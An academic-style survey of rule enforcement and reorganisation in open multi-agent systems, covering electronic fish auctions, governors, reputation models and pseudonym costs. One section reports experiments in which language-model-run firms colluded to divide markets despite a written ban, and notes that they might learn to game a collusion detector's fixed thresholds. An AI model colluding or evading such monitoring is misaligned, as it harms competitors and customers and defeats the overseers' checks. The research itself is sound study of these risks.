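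However, regimentation works only on what the governor can detect. Sellers in Blanes have to put fish of different quality into separate lots, but can earn more by hiding poor fish in a good lot. Remote controls cannot prevent this, so the market relies on three checks: a staff member inspects and labels each box, the auctioneer can split a suspicious lot, and buyers can return a lot that turns out to be mixed. With each successive check, the market spends more time and a cheating seller loses more in price and prestige. Some sellers still get away with it. Sellers are also not supposed to sell outside the market, but they save 14% tax and a 2% commission by doing so. The market cannot stop them itself and leaves the matter to the tax authorities.

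A general objection is that the rules cover messages, not intentions. Buyers in Blanes may use mobile phones in the hall. If five of them agree by phone to let the price fall and share the fish, every bid they make is still valid. Noriega's approach accepts this limit. The market holds agents only to the commitments they make in messages, so it can admit agents of any internal design. As safeguards against collusion, the market boss in Blanes can suspend a session if buyers are evidently colluding, and Fishmarket lets sellers set a reserve price, which Blanes does not. Noriega argued that with governors, one can prove that buyers in the 1996 version of Fishmarket cannot stall, bid too early or impersonate each other, whatever their design. Such a proof would show that the procedure is fair, but the price could still result from a secret agreement.

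### From one auction to any institution

The IIIA researchers went on to generalise Fishmarket into what they called electronic institutions. Noriega (2006), in *Fencing the Open Fields*, compares an institution to "a nicely fenced plot in an open field", where agents can rely on rules that do not hold outside. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, describe the parts, using a market in which several buyers and sellers trade at once:

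- The shared language defines which messages exist and what they mean.

- Each scene is a graph of states. A message is valid if it matches one of the arrows leaving the current state and meets the conditions attached to that arrow. A condition might be that buyers may accept only the lowest offer. A scene also sets a minimum and maximum number of agents for each role, and the states in which they can enter or leave.

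- A second graph, the performative structure, shows which scenes an agent may move to, depending on its role. In the example, traders first gather in a meeting room. When enough of them want the same goods, a manager opens a trading room, and each trader enters it as either a buyer or a seller. Some moves require several agents to wait for each other.

- Norms create obligations that last beyond one message. Their form is "if an agent has said this in one scene, and has not yet said that in another, then it must say the following". For example, a buyer who has won and has not yet paid must pay.

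Designers draw these graphs in a tool called ISLANDER. A second tool, AMELI, reads the resulting file and runs the institution, with a governor for each agent and other programs that manage the scenes and the moves between them. AMELI can run any institution drawn in ISLANDER, so a designer can build a hospital instead of an auction without writing new enforcement software. *Engineering Open Multi-Agent Systems as Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, de la Cruz and colleagues, 2004) presented the full set of tools, which also helps with analysing institutions and building agents. d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues later developed a complete computational model of electronic institutions.

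One objection is that newcomers must already share the institution's vocabulary. Hewitt and de Jong had argued that independently built systems have no such common reference. Noriega agreed in 2006 that both sides must be able to understand the messages, which requires compatible formats and some agreement on what the terms refer to. He answered that the institution defines and upholds these conventions, though only for dealings within it. An institution for boiler repairs could rule that "Thursday morning" ends at noon. Heating firms could keep other definitions in their own offices, but each would have to translate between the two before it could join.

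Another objection is that governors are a point of failure. If a governor wrongly blocks a valid message, its agent can do nothing, and an error in the code that all governors share affects every agent. Noriega replied that the auction house writes the governors, so it can test and certify them. It needs to verify only one kind of governor for each role, rather than an unlimited number of programs written by strangers. This seems right, but it makes the safety of the whole system depend on a small piece of software and whoever runs it.

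Departures are harder to handle in a general institution than in the fish auction. In Esteva and colleagues' design, the software removes an agent from the institution only once the agent has left all its scenes, which a crashed program cannot do properly. Designers can add a time limit after which the scene moves on without an answer, but they have to remember to do this for each state in which an agent might vanish. An obligation also remains on record until the agent fulfils it, so the other agents can see what is missing but still have to do without it.

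### What people used

There is little evidence from real use, though it goes beyond simulation. Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar describe a tournament in which undergraduates at the Swiss university EPFL wrote buyer programs that competed in a version of Fishmarket. The tournament tested the auction with agents that its designers had not written, but it was an exercise, and the students had no money at stake.

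MASFIT applied the approach to real fish auctions. *MASFIT* (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that let buyers take part in several fish markets at once through software agents. Buyers in the hall continued as before but now also competed with remote buyers. Each remote buyer's agent had a governor that controlled what passed between it and the auctions. To help newcomers with the vocabulary, the developers supplied a kit for building agents that already followed the auction's conventions, and an environment for training them on data from past auctions. According to Noriega, by 2006 users were testing a working system, and its commercial launch depended on the business plan of the company involved.

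Noriega's largest example was Compranet, the Mexican federal government's procurement system. The government introduced it gradually from 1996, and the law required federal ministries and state-owned companies to buy through it. Suppliers submitted bids by fixed deadlines, and the system kept the bids secret until the award and stored copies of the documents in case of appeals. Compranet shows that a fixed procedure can handle a large and changing set of outsiders with conflicting interests. It is weaker evidence about software agents, because the government built it as an online service for organisations and could also rely on courts and auditors.

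### A controller beside each agent

Naftaly Minsky, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, developed a way to apply common rules without a central institution. In law-governed interaction, which he and Victoria Ungureanu described in 2000, each agent has its own controller, and all the controllers apply the same written law.

1. An agent joins by connecting to a controller and adopting the law. The controller starts a record for the agent, which might contain its role and remaining credit.

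2. When the agent sends a message, its controller looks up what the law prescribes for that message, given the record. The controller may forward the message, change it or block it, and may update the record.

3. The recipient's controller applies the law again before delivering the message. The two controllers can check that they are using the same law by comparing a short code computed from its text.

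The law can refer only to the message and the record of the agent concerned. A controller can therefore decide on its own, and the system can grow without overloading a server. If one controller fails, only its agent is cut off. In an electronic institution, by contrast, the governor works with a copy of the institution's current state and the programs that manage the scenes.

This independence causes problems when agents share a budget. Suppose a wholesaler with 100 in credit runs two buying agents. If each agent's record shows 100, they can spend 200 between them. The law could give each agent 50, but then neither could buy a box for 60. It could instead make both agents check with a third one that holds the account, but that brings back a central component. An auction also needs a single place where all the bids arrive, or nobody can tell whether two of them collided. Minsky's method therefore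 suits rules about what each agent does, such as a limit on its messages, better than decisions about something that agents share.

Controllers also have to be trustworthy, because a wholesaler that ran its own altered controller could ignore the law while appearing to follow it. Minsky's solution was to have a trusted service run or certify the controllers. Strangers then all have to trust this service instead of each other.

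### Changing the rules while the system runs

Designers of any of these systems cannot foresee every case. Fishmarket therefore lets the market boss, a program that a person would probably supervise, close the market early. On the boss's order, the staff stop admitting newcomers, end the current round, settle all accounts and return unsold goods to their sellers. This stops a market that has gone wrong, but somebody still has to write better rules.

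In *Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (2009), Alexander Artikis proposed letting a system's members change its rules themselves. The paper divides the rules into fixed parts and replaceable parts. When a member proposes replacing a replaceable part, a second procedure, such as a vote, decides on the proposal. Members may also be able to replace the rules of the vote through a third procedure. The designers can measure how far a proposed set of rules is from the current set, and restrict changes that go too far.

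In the fish auction, for example, there might be three ways to resolve a collision, two ways to treat a bid without cover (blocking it or imposing a fine), and two lengths for the pause between prices. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible sets of rules. If members may change only one rule at a time, they can move from any set to four others, two by changing the collision rule and one by changing each of the other two rules. The designers can check all 12 sets before the market opens and remove any that are unsafe.

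The method only partly answers the objection, because members choose among options the designers have already thought of. If anyone can join and vote, it also creates a risk that fixed rules do not have, since a group of newcomers could abolish the fine and then bid without cover. Designers can prevent this by keeping the most important safety rules out of the replaceable part or by giving votes only to established members, but both measures reduce what the members can repair.

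Artikis demonstrated the method on a formal model of agents sharing a resource. In a 2012 article, whose abstract appears in P2P Foundation's *Engineering Self-Organising Electronic Institutions*, Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Artikis took up the related problem of allocating scarce resources without central control. They expected members to break rules both by mistake and on purpose. Their rules drew on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and water for generations, where the people affected by the rules usually had a say in changing them. They tested these rules in simulations, which left open how well real strangers would govern such a system.

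### Language-model agents under institutional rules

Language-model agents change the balance between these methods. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts classic systems, where software enforced explicit rules, with language-model agents, whose norms are mostly principles in ordinary language. To get agents to follow these principles, developers rely on training and on the model's ability to correct itself. Language-model agents can read rules they have never seen before, which reduces the vocabulary problem, but they may still break rules they understand.

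Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this with two simulated firms that sold the same two products. Each firm was run by a language model, which chose how much of each product to make. The firms could collude by dividing the market, so that each dominated one product. The researchers used three models, alone and in mixed pairs, and ran each of the following conditions 90 times:

| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
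|---|---|
| No rules against collusion | 50.0% |
| A written ban in the firms' instructions | 44.4% |
| Public rules with automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% |

The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it than without it. The automatic system worked much better. It imposed 427 fines, starting at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rising to 100% for repeated violations. It also imposed 12 suspensions, during which a firm could not produce. Apart from those suspensions, this was enforcement and not regimentation, because the system never changed a firm's decision.

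The researchers measured collusion by the same two signs the detector looked for, concentrated markets and specialised firms. Firms that learned to collude in some less visible way would therefore have escaped the fines and also appeared not to collude in the results. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game the fixed thresholds. The experiment also did not let firms enter or leave the market, so it does not show whether fines would deter a firm that planned to leave. *Institutional AI* (2026), a companion paper on the general framework, builds explicitly on ISLANDER and AMELI.

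*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) turned seven historical institutions, including the governments of Tang China and the United States, into executable rules for language-model agents. It used the same software and underlying model in every case and changed only the rules. This is a good way to compare rules, but it leaves out the independent designers that make a system open in Hewitt's sense.

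In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tested regimentation in a simulated mining settlement whose five inhabitants had duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. The settlement's software checked every attempted action against the state of the world, and accepted it or refused it with a reason. The researchers then replaced the simple programs that controlled the inhabitants with a language model. The model produced 2,581 claims that a duty was complete, and the software never accepted a false one. When the researchers shut down an inhabitant's program in the middle of a task, the duty stayed in the settlement's records, so a replacement could take it up.

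The guarantees did not make the inhabitants effective. In another test, the researchers gave them a false report from a source they trusted. Those who believed it made about 900 useless attempts per simulated week. The software refused all 5,455 of these attempts and kept the records correct. Marsden and colleagues ran only three trials of each condition in this part of the study and did not test a capable agent looking for a way around the rules.

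## Simulated haulage markets: reorganising when agents drop out

The records of an electronic institution can show that a vanished agent left a duty unfinished, but another agent still has to take over the work. In the early 2000s, researchers in socionics, a German programme that applied sociology to multi-agent systems, studied how agents could arrange this among themselves. In one project, computer scientists in Saarbrücken and sociologists in Hamburg used case studies of how transport and logistics firms cooperate to build simulated markets. Firms in these markets could found, change and dissolve organisations while they traded. Changing roles, links or authority in a running system is called reorganisation.

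### From separate firms to a single agent

Customers in the simulated market place orders with deadlines, and an order may combine several types of task. Each provider has the resources for only some types. For example, a customer may want frozen fish collected in Hamburg, stored overnight and delivered in Munich. A haulier with one refrigerated lorry can accept the whole order and subcontract what it cannot do itself. It can look for new partners for each order, or found a longer-term organisation that offers the complete service. Firms can send only a limited number of messages, too few to ask everyone, so it helps to know reliable partners already.

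The project modelled these organisations as holonic agents. The writer Arthur Koestler had coined "holon" for something that is a whole in itself and also part of a larger whole, as an organ is. Schillo and Fischer (2004), in *A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent Organisation*, define a holon as

h = (Head, Subholons, C).

The subholons are the members. The head is one or more members who represent the organisation to outsiders and coordinate its work, and C is the set of commitments that members accept when they join. If firms P, Q and R form an organisation under P, then h = ({P}, {P, Q, R}, C). A customer deals with P as if it were a single firm and does not need to know that Q will drive the lorry. A firm on its own is also a holon. It is its own head and only member, and it has no commitments. Because firms and organisations are both holons, an organisation can join a larger one just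 as a firm can.

Members give up part of their autonomy to the head. Schillo and Fischer distinguish several kinds of autonomy that a firm can lose separately: choosing its own tasks, planning its own work, negotiating its income, speaking for itself to customers, and leaving when it likes. They conclude that an organisation nested inside another should not allow more autonomy than the outer one. For example, if a group forbids an alliance inside it to leave, but the alliance lets its own members leave at any time, they could all leave and the alliance would disappear from the group without permission.

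Hahn, Fley and Schillo, in *Optimisation of Multiagent Organsiation for Robustness*, compare a pure market with five forms of organisation:

| Form | How members pass on tasks | Who represents them | Other memberships | How they share profit | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Payment | One or all | No limit | Payment for each task | The task is complete |
| Virtual enterprise | Payment or favours | All members | Only for other products | Payment or favours | One member objects |
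| Alliance | Payment or favours | One elected member | Only for other products | Agreed shares | One member pays to end it |
| Strategic network | Instructions | One member with authority | Only for other products | Agreed shares | One member gives notice |
| Group | Instructions | One member with authority | None | Fixed income | The head gives notice |
| Corporation | Members merge into one agent | The merged agent | None | No separate shares | It cannot end |

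A favour here means deliberately departing from the normal price, for example by doing a job cheaply in the hope that the partner will do the same later. The idea comes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. The forms also differ in purpose, which widens from a single task in the market, to one product in the middle forms, to any task in a group or corporation.

Even the head of a group has authority only because the other firms agreed to it while the system was running. Agents with different owners can therefore form a hierarchy, but only if the owners see a benefit in joining.

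### Measuring robustness

Schillo, Bürckert and colleagues (2001), in *Towards a Definition of Robustness for Market-Style Open Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a definition of robustness for such markets. A robust system's performance declines gradually when something disturbs it, instead of collapsing. The disturbance might be a growing population, a change in the tasks, or the loss of some agents. There are three measures of performance:

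- the number of messages that agents need to match orders with providers
- the share of orders that no provider takes
- the share of assigned orders that fail.

If customers place 200 orders, ten find no provider, and 19 of the other 190 fail, the unassigned rate is 5% and the failure rate is 10%. Researchers need both figures because providers could reduce the failure rate by refusing difficult orders, which would raise the unassigned rate. However, both measures are crude for assessing safety, since a failed delivery of medicine counts the same as a failed delivery of furniture.

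### Four kinds of experiment

Hahn and colleagues summarise a series of experiments with this model. In 2002 Knabe compared the forms mainly without disturbance. In some runs all organisations had the same form, in others different forms competed, and in others the firms could found, change and dissolve organisations as orders came in. Every form needed significantly fewer messages than the market and left significantly fewer orders unassigned. The forms differed much less from one another, although the more hierarchical ones generally did better. Letting firms choose their form saved messages but had no significant effect on unassigned orders.

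Schillo and Spresny then increased the number of agents while keeping the ratio of orders to providers constant. In further runs they also made the orders more complex. The number of messages rose significantly less than in a pure market when firms could form organisations and move to more hierarchical ones. A likely reason is that a customer can contact one head instead of each firm in an organisation. If 100 firms form organisations of five, for example, a customer can reach all of them through 20 heads.

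In the dropout experiment, 5% of the agents left after several rounds, while the tasks and other conditions stayed the same. Fewer tasks failed in organisations than in the market, because organisations could recover tasks from agents that had dropped out. The more hierarchical forms did this especially well, except for the corporation, which was the most hierarchical.

This may be because the organisational forms in the model replace lost agents differently. When an independent subcontractor disappears, the firm that hired it has to find a replacement on the market before the deadline. The head of a group can instruct another member to take over. But the members of a corporation have merged into one agent, so if that agent drops out, there is probably nobody left inside to reassign its work. A group may be similarly vulnerable if it loses its head. Schillo and Fischer note that having several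 heads avoids a single point of failure, though the heads then have to spend more effort on coordination.

The fourth kind of experiment changed the mix of tasks in customers' orders and measured the price of completing an order. Before the change, organisations were cheaper than the market. Afterwards, they were all more expensive than the market for a few rounds, because they still had the overhead of a structure built for the old products, but then their prices fell below the market's again. The less hierarchical forms adapted faster, which reverses the pattern from the dropout experiment. No form was best in every situation, so a designer has to judge whether a system is more likely to lose members or to face new kinds of work.

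In an open system, however, firms decide what to join, so the designer cannot assign them an organisational form. Knabe found that the more hierarchical forms left fewer orders unassigned but did not earn higher incomes than the looser ones. Firms had developed preferences for particular partners, which could bring in as much work as a better organisation did. Where membership was not exclusive, members also often traded on their own account, which reduced their organisation's income. Self-interested firms may therefore avoid the form that would best protect the market against dropouts.

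### Rewiring one relation at a time

Kota, Gibbins and Jennings, in *Decentralised Approaches for Self-Adaptation in Agent Organisations*, developed a method that needs no head and no list of organisational forms. Their example is a university network. A computer in a graphics lab gets maps of Seoul from a machine in the geography lab, until that machine's owner switches it off and goes on holiday. The graphics computer then requests the maps from a neighbour, which fetches them from another geography machine. After a while, the graphics computer and the second geography machine detect the traffic between them and connect directly, so the neighbour no longer has to fetch the maps.

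Two agents can be acquaintances, peers, or superior and subordinate. An agent passes work mainly to its subordinates, and turns to its peers if neither it nor its subordinates can do the job. More relations give it more choice but also take more time to search. Each agent repeatedly adjusts its relations as follows:

1. It picks k of its acquaintances at random, including its current peers, superiors and subordinates.

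2. With each one, it works out the value of every possible change to their relation, based on their past dealings.

3. The two agents make the change with the highest value, or leave the relation alone if no change has a positive value.

The value of a change is

V = Δload_x + Δload_y + Δload_OA + Δcost_comm + Δcost_reorg.

V adds up the effects on the workloads of agent x, agent y and other agents, the cost of messages and the cost of reorganising, with savings counted as positive. Suppose x considers taking y as a subordinate. Over 1,000 time steps, x has passed on 200 pieces of work and been overloaded in 300 of the steps. Considering one more relation adds 0.5 units to x's workload each time, so having y as a subordinate would have added 0.5 × 200 × 300/1,000 = 30 units. Suppose also that it would have added 5 units to y's workload, taken 45 units off other agents' workloads and saved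 32 messages at 0.25 units each, and that changing the relation costs 1 unit. Then V = −30 − 5 + 45 + 8 − 1 = 17, and the two agents make the change.

These calculations also take up capacity. An agent uses its spare capacity for them, and when it is busy, it checks more acquaintances if a larger share of recent checks led to changes. Suppose an agent has 24 acquaintances and each check uses 0.25 units of capacity. With 2 units to spare, it checks 8 of them. If one check leads to a change and the agent then becomes fully loaded, it checks 24 × 1/8 = 3 in the next step. It always checks at least one. Limiting checks was important in the simulations, because the organisation's costs exceeded its rewards when agents checked every acquaintance at every step and each check used a lot of capacity.

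Newcomers have no past dealings, so step 2 would undervalue them. An overloaded agent therefore looks for the most common service in its queue that none of its subordinates provides. It then randomly picks an acquaintance that offers this service, possibly a newcomer, and makes it a subordinate. Kota and colleagues also gave older dealings less weight to cope with agents whose abilities change.

The experiments used up to 25 initial agents and averaged each result over 1,000 runs. The table covers the hardest setting, in which temporary agents came and went while agents gradually gained or lost services. It shows profit as a percentage of that earned by a central method with a free, always current directory of every agent's abilities and workload.

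| Method | Varied tasks, services gained | Varied tasks, services lost | Similar tasks, services gained | Similar tasks, services lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| Without giving older dealings less weight | 88% | 77% | 71% | 68% |
| Without the search for new subordinates | 79% | 79% | 61% | 66% |
| Random changes | 73% | 69% | 50% | 41% |
| Better version of an earlier token-based method | 60% | 44% | 38% | 27% |

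Across all their experiments, Kota and colleagues report an average advantage of 40% over the token-based methods and 20% over random changes. The second comparison is more informative because the token-based methods, which they had to adapt from a different kind of network, did worse than random changes.

In another test, temporary agents joined at step 500 and left at step 1,500. The rate of reorganisation jumped when they arrived and returned to normal by about step 700. It returned to normal even faster after they left, because the permanent agents could go back to their old structure. The departing agents' unfinished tasks passed to the permanent agents, so no work was lost. The test therefore shows how well a structure recovers from an orderly departure, but not whether the system would detect a crashed agent and recover its work.

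The method also relies on cooperation. Agents accept any work that a superior or peer gives them, and each supplies its own figures for calculating V. A firm competing for work could exaggerate its load to avoid an unprofitable relation, so the method is better suited to the computers of one university than to rival hauliers.

### Planned and bottom-up change

In *Reorganisation and Self-organisation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Picard, Hübner and colleagues use "reorganisation" more narrowly, for changes to an organisation written down as roles, rules or links of authority. Either a designer or the agents can make these changes. In self-organisation, agents act on local information without knowing the whole organisation, and their combined actions produce a new structure. Kota's method is close to this. The socionics researchers also called their firms self-organising, but the firms chose among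 forms the designers had specified, which is closer to planned reorganisation.

A planned change has four stages: noticing that the organisation no longer works, designing alternatives, selecting one and implementing it. Designers can fix the timing beforehand, as when a football team agrees to change formation after 30 minutes, or leave it to an agent that monitors performance. As with Artikis's replaceable rules, they can check planned alternatives in advance, but only those they have thought of. Self-organisation can respond to situations nobody planned for, but it is harder to prove that it will settle into an acceptable structure.

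Both kinds of change can go wrong while they are under way, for example by leaving tasks orphaned. Picard and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the new organisation abolishes its role while it still has commitments under that role. Suppose a network of hauliers abolishes the job of night dispatcher on Wednesday, after the dispatcher has promised a customer a delivery on Friday. Unless the plan transfers that promise to someone, the lorry may not arrive even if every firm follows its new instructions correctly. A notice period gives the firms time to hand over commitments, but it does not help when an agent crashes.

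Authority can also become unclear. If P passes work to Q, Q to R, and R back to P, the work may circulate without anyone doing it. Kota and colleagues prevent this by forbidding loops in the chain of command. Schillo and Fischer's holons allow a firm to belong to several organisations, so it must tell from each request which organisation is involved. This works only if the firm's commitments in those organisations do not conflict. Schillo and Fischer's model assumes members keep their commitments and does not address sanctions.

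The diagnosis may also be wrong, because poor results may come from a goal that is impossible under any structure. Even if the organisation is at fault, the problem may lie in its roles or in the agents that currently fill them. For example, replacing the dispatcher will not help if the network has too few lorries.

Finally, a system may reorganise so often that it never benefits. Suppose an organisation costs 10 more per order than the market for three rounds after each change in the tasks, and 5 less in every later round. With one order per round, it needs six later rounds to recover the extra 30, and so breaks even after nine. If the tasks change every five rounds, it costs more than the market overall, even though it adapts successfully each time. Including the cost of change in the decision, as Kota and colleagues do, reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the agents estimate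 the benefits from past work.

Picard and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by letting agents reorganise within fixed constraints that they cannot violate. For example, a haulage network could let firms change partners freely but block any planned departure until another firm has accepted the departing firm's deliveries.

### From simulated markets to real ones

Simulations can repeatedly remove 5% of the firms from a freight market to compare how well different organisations cope, which nobody could do in a real market. They can also reveal mechanisms that probably apply outside the simulation. The dropout result, for instance, fits the condition that a task can be recovered only if a surviving agent knows about it and can get someone to do it. This condition would also hold for real hauliers.

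The ranking of the forms is less certain, because it may depend on how the researchers set up the market. The limit on messages, for example, probably favoured organisations, since their members had to search for partners less often. Knabe fixed prices, so firms could not compete by bargaining. The dropout experiment tested a single loss of 5% of agents, not steady turnover or the sudden loss of half the market. The results on changing tasks were still unpublished when Hahn and colleagues summarised them.

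Hahn and colleagues also doubted that the forms they had tested, which human firms had found useful, were the best ones for software agents. Combining all the options for the eight attributes in their model gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 19,440 possible forms. They proposed to search these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the forms that perform best, combines their attributes and makes occasional random changes. They were still building the software. Such a search could find forms that no firm has tried, but it would select those that suit the simulated market, including any unrealistic features of that market.

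Kota and colleagues also acknowledged that their method still needed testing in real systems, and suggested trying it on computing grids that run large scientific calculations or business processes.

Real markets also contain firms that accept work and cheat. *Social Reputation* (Hahn, Fley and colleagues, 2007) added such firms to a simulated market with 30 customers. The market started with 30 providers, and 30 more arrived at round 35 and another 30 at round 70. A fifth of the providers were cheaters. Firms could form organisations, and they stopped giving work to any provider they had identified as a cheater. After each new group arrived, fraud fell faster and further than before. In a separate test, with 90 providers present from the start, firms that exchanged information about cheaters suffered less fraud if they could also form organisations, because they could then rely on trustworthy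 fellow members.

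## Choosing partners among strangers: the FIRE reputation model and the cost of cheap names

Firms in Hahn and colleagues' simulated market stopped giving work to providers they had identified as cheaters. This is harder in an open system, because a new arrival knows nobody, and a cheater can leave and come back under another name. In *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) presented FIRE, a model that helps agents judge strangers but does not deal with changes of name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) had already proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that when new names are free, honest newcomers face a disadvantage that no convention among the members can substantially reduce.

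Trust here means an agent's own estimate of how likely another agent is to do what the first agent needs. Reputation means what third parties have observed of the other agent's past behaviour.

### Where FIRE gets its information

FIRE assumes an open system without a central authority, so each agent works out for itself whom to trust. After every transaction it rates its partner from −1 to +1 on some aspect of the service, such as quality or punctuality, and it keeps the last ten ratings for each partner. It can draw on four sources:

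- Its own experience: the ratings it gave the other agent in earlier dealings.

- Role-based rules, which its owner writes: one rule might predict that an ordinary seller will deliver slightly less than it promised (−0.2), with a low influence of 0.3. Another might predict complete honesty (+1) from agents with the same owner, with the full influence of 1.

- Witnesses' reports: the agent asks two acquaintances who are likely to know the provider. Each of them either passes on its own ratings or names two others to ask. The search ends when the agent has enough witnesses or a chain of referrals reaches five links.

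- References that the rated agent carries: after each job, a provider asks the customer for a digitally signed rating, which it can show to later customers but cannot alter.

References were the new element in FIRE. A sensible provider shows only its best ones, so they probably exaggerate its quality. But a customer can get them immediately from the provider, without having dealt with it before or having to search for witnesses.

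### From ratings to a score

FIRE computes a score for each source as a weighted average of the ratings vᵢ:

T = Σωᵢvᵢ / Σωᵢ, with ωᵢ = e^(−Δt/λ).

Here Δt is the age of the rating, and λ sets how fast its weight declines. Huynh and colleagues chose λ so that a rating loses half its weight in five rounds of the simulation. For a role-based rule, the weight is the rule's stated influence instead.

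Each score has a reliability between 0 and 1:

ρ = (1 − e^(−γΣωᵢ)) × (1 − ½ · Σωᵢ|vᵢ − T| / Σωᵢ).

The left-hand factor rises as the agent collects more and fresher ratings, and the right-hand factor falls as the ratings disagree. With the default γ of 0.69, a single fresh rating gives a reliability of 0.5.

The overall score is an average of the scores from the four sources, each weighted by its reliability ρ multiplied by a fixed importance W. The default W is 2 for own experience, 2 for rules, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. The overall reliability is the sum of the Wρ values divided by the sum of the W values, which is 5.5 with these defaults.

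Suppose the seventh heating firm has been in the market for a week. A householder's assistant has never used it, finds no witnesses and has no rule that applies. The firm shows two references, a 0.9 from today and a 0.6 from five days ago. If one round is a day, the calculation is as follows:

1. The weights are 1 and 0.5, so the score is (0.9 + 0.3)/1.5 = 0.8.

2. The weights add up to 1.5, which makes the left-hand factor 0.65. The ratings differ from 0.8 by a weighted average of 0.13, which makes the right-hand factor 0.93. The reliability of the references is therefore 0.60.

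3. With no other source, the overall score stays at 0.8. The overall reliability is only 0.5 × 0.60/5.5, or about 5%.

If the assistant then books the firm and rates the visit at −0.5, its own rating has a weight of 2 × 0.5 = 1, while the two references together have a weight of 0.3. The overall score falls to −0.20.

The simulated customers compared known providers by score alone, so a provider whose score of 0.8 was only 5% reliable would have beaten one with a well-established score of 0.7.

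FIRE gives no score to a new provider that has no references yet. Huynh and colleagues suggested that such a provider could join a scheme that vouches for its members, as a car dealer becomes an authorised dealer. Customers' role-based rules would then cover it.

### FIRE in simulation

The simulated market had 100 providers of one service. Ten were good (worth 5 to 10 units of utility to a customer on average), 40 were ordinary (0 to 5), 45 were bad (−10 to 0) and five were erratic. A provider picked at random was therefore worth about −0.5 units. Quality also declined with distance from the customer, so two honest customers could rate the same provider differently.

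Each group of 500 customers used FIRE, SPORAS or no trust model. SPORAS is a centralised system that collects everybody's ratings and gives each provider a single reputation. In a separate run, Huynh and colleagues compared FIRE with a version without references. The table shows average utility per interaction.

| Customers' method | 1st interaction | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPORAS | 0.20 | 3.53 | 3.62 |
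| FIRE | −0.16 | 5.06 | 5.53 |
| FIRE without references (separate run) | −0.50 | 0.40 | 2.57 |
| FIRE (same separate run) | 0.71 | 5.02 | 5.89 |

FIRE did better than SPORAS with much less information. After ten rounds, it used an average of 3.3 ratings per evaluation, compared with 15.6 for SPORAS. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to the extra weight FIRE gives to a customer's own experience, which already reflects that customer's distance from the provider.

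In the next tests, the market changed after each round. When up to 2% of the providers were replaced, customers using FIRE still gained about 6 units per interaction. Replacing up to 5% of the customers lowered the gain slightly, because the newcomers had few witnesses to ask. The hardest single change gave each provider a 2% chance per round of switching to a different type, much as the heating firm's update changed its scheduler's behaviour. FIRE's gain fell to about 4, and SPORAS did no better than random choice. With all the changes combined, including agents that moved, FIRE's gain was between 4 and 5, and SPORAS again did no better than random choice.

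These turnover rates are fairly low. If at most 2% of providers leave per round, a provider stays for at least 50 rounds on average, ten times as long as a rating takes to lose half its weight. Huynh and colleagues report similar trends at higher and lower rates but give no figures for them.

The value of references also depends on the market. *FIRE* (2004), by Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, describes an earlier version in which only ten of the 100 providers were bad. FIRE gained about 40% more than SPORAS, but the benefit of references disappeared after 44 interactions. From then on, customers were occasionally slightly worse off using references than not using them, probably because providers showed only their best references.

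### What FIRE takes for granted

Every result above assumes that agents share their ratings willingly and honestly. Huynh and colleagues called this unrealistic for an open system and left dishonest ratings to later work. If agents can lie, a bad heating firm could set up two sham customers, collect a perfect reference from each and present a score of 1.

The simulated providers also never changed their names. Customers usually chose the provider with the highest score but sometimes tried an unknown one, which they expected to be as good as the average they had experienced so far. A provider with a bad record could therefore improve its prospects by returning under a new name. This tactic, called whitewashing, also weakened expulsion in the electronic fish market.

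SPORAS starts every newcomer at the lowest possible reputation and never lets anyone fall below it, so no agent can improve its reputation by taking a new name. But an honest newcomer starts with the same reputation as the worst cheater, which may discourage it from joining.

### Friedman and Resnick's game

Friedman and Resnick asked whether a cleverer convention could deter whitewashing without treating newcomers badly. In their game, a fraction α of the players leaves in each period for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of newcomers arrives. The players then pair up at random, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other gets −1.

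All players can see the complete record of every name. But between periods a player can replace its name for free, and nobody can then tell it from a real newcomer.

If names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous period. A cheater gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period. If names are free, the cheater avoids that loss by coming back as a newcomer under a new name.

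The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats. This would deter deliberate cheating, but a single mistake would also end cooperation. If each of 10,000 players makes a mistake once in 1,000 periods, there are about ten mistakes per period, so cooperation would end almost at once. Punishing newcomers only after a period in which someone cheated does not help much either, because almost every period would include a mistake that counts as cheating.

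A convention that does survive mistakes is to make newcomers accept worse treatment than veterans. Two veterans cooperate when they meet, and so do two newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer has to cooperate, while the veteran cheats with probability q. Anyone who breaks these rules has to start again under a new name.

The probability q has to be just high enough to deter cheating. A cheater gains 1. With probability 1 − α it is still in the game in the next period, where it is now a newcomer. If dues apply, it loses 2 when it meets a veteran, and 1 when it meets another newcomer, whom it could have cheated as a veteran. In a large population with few mistakes, the gain equals the expected loss when

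1 = (1 − α) · q · [2(1 − α) + α], so q = 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

With 5% turnover, veterans cheat newcomers 54% of the time. The average payoff per player and period is

1 − α/(2 − α),

which is 0.974 at 5% turnover and 0.889 at 20%, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

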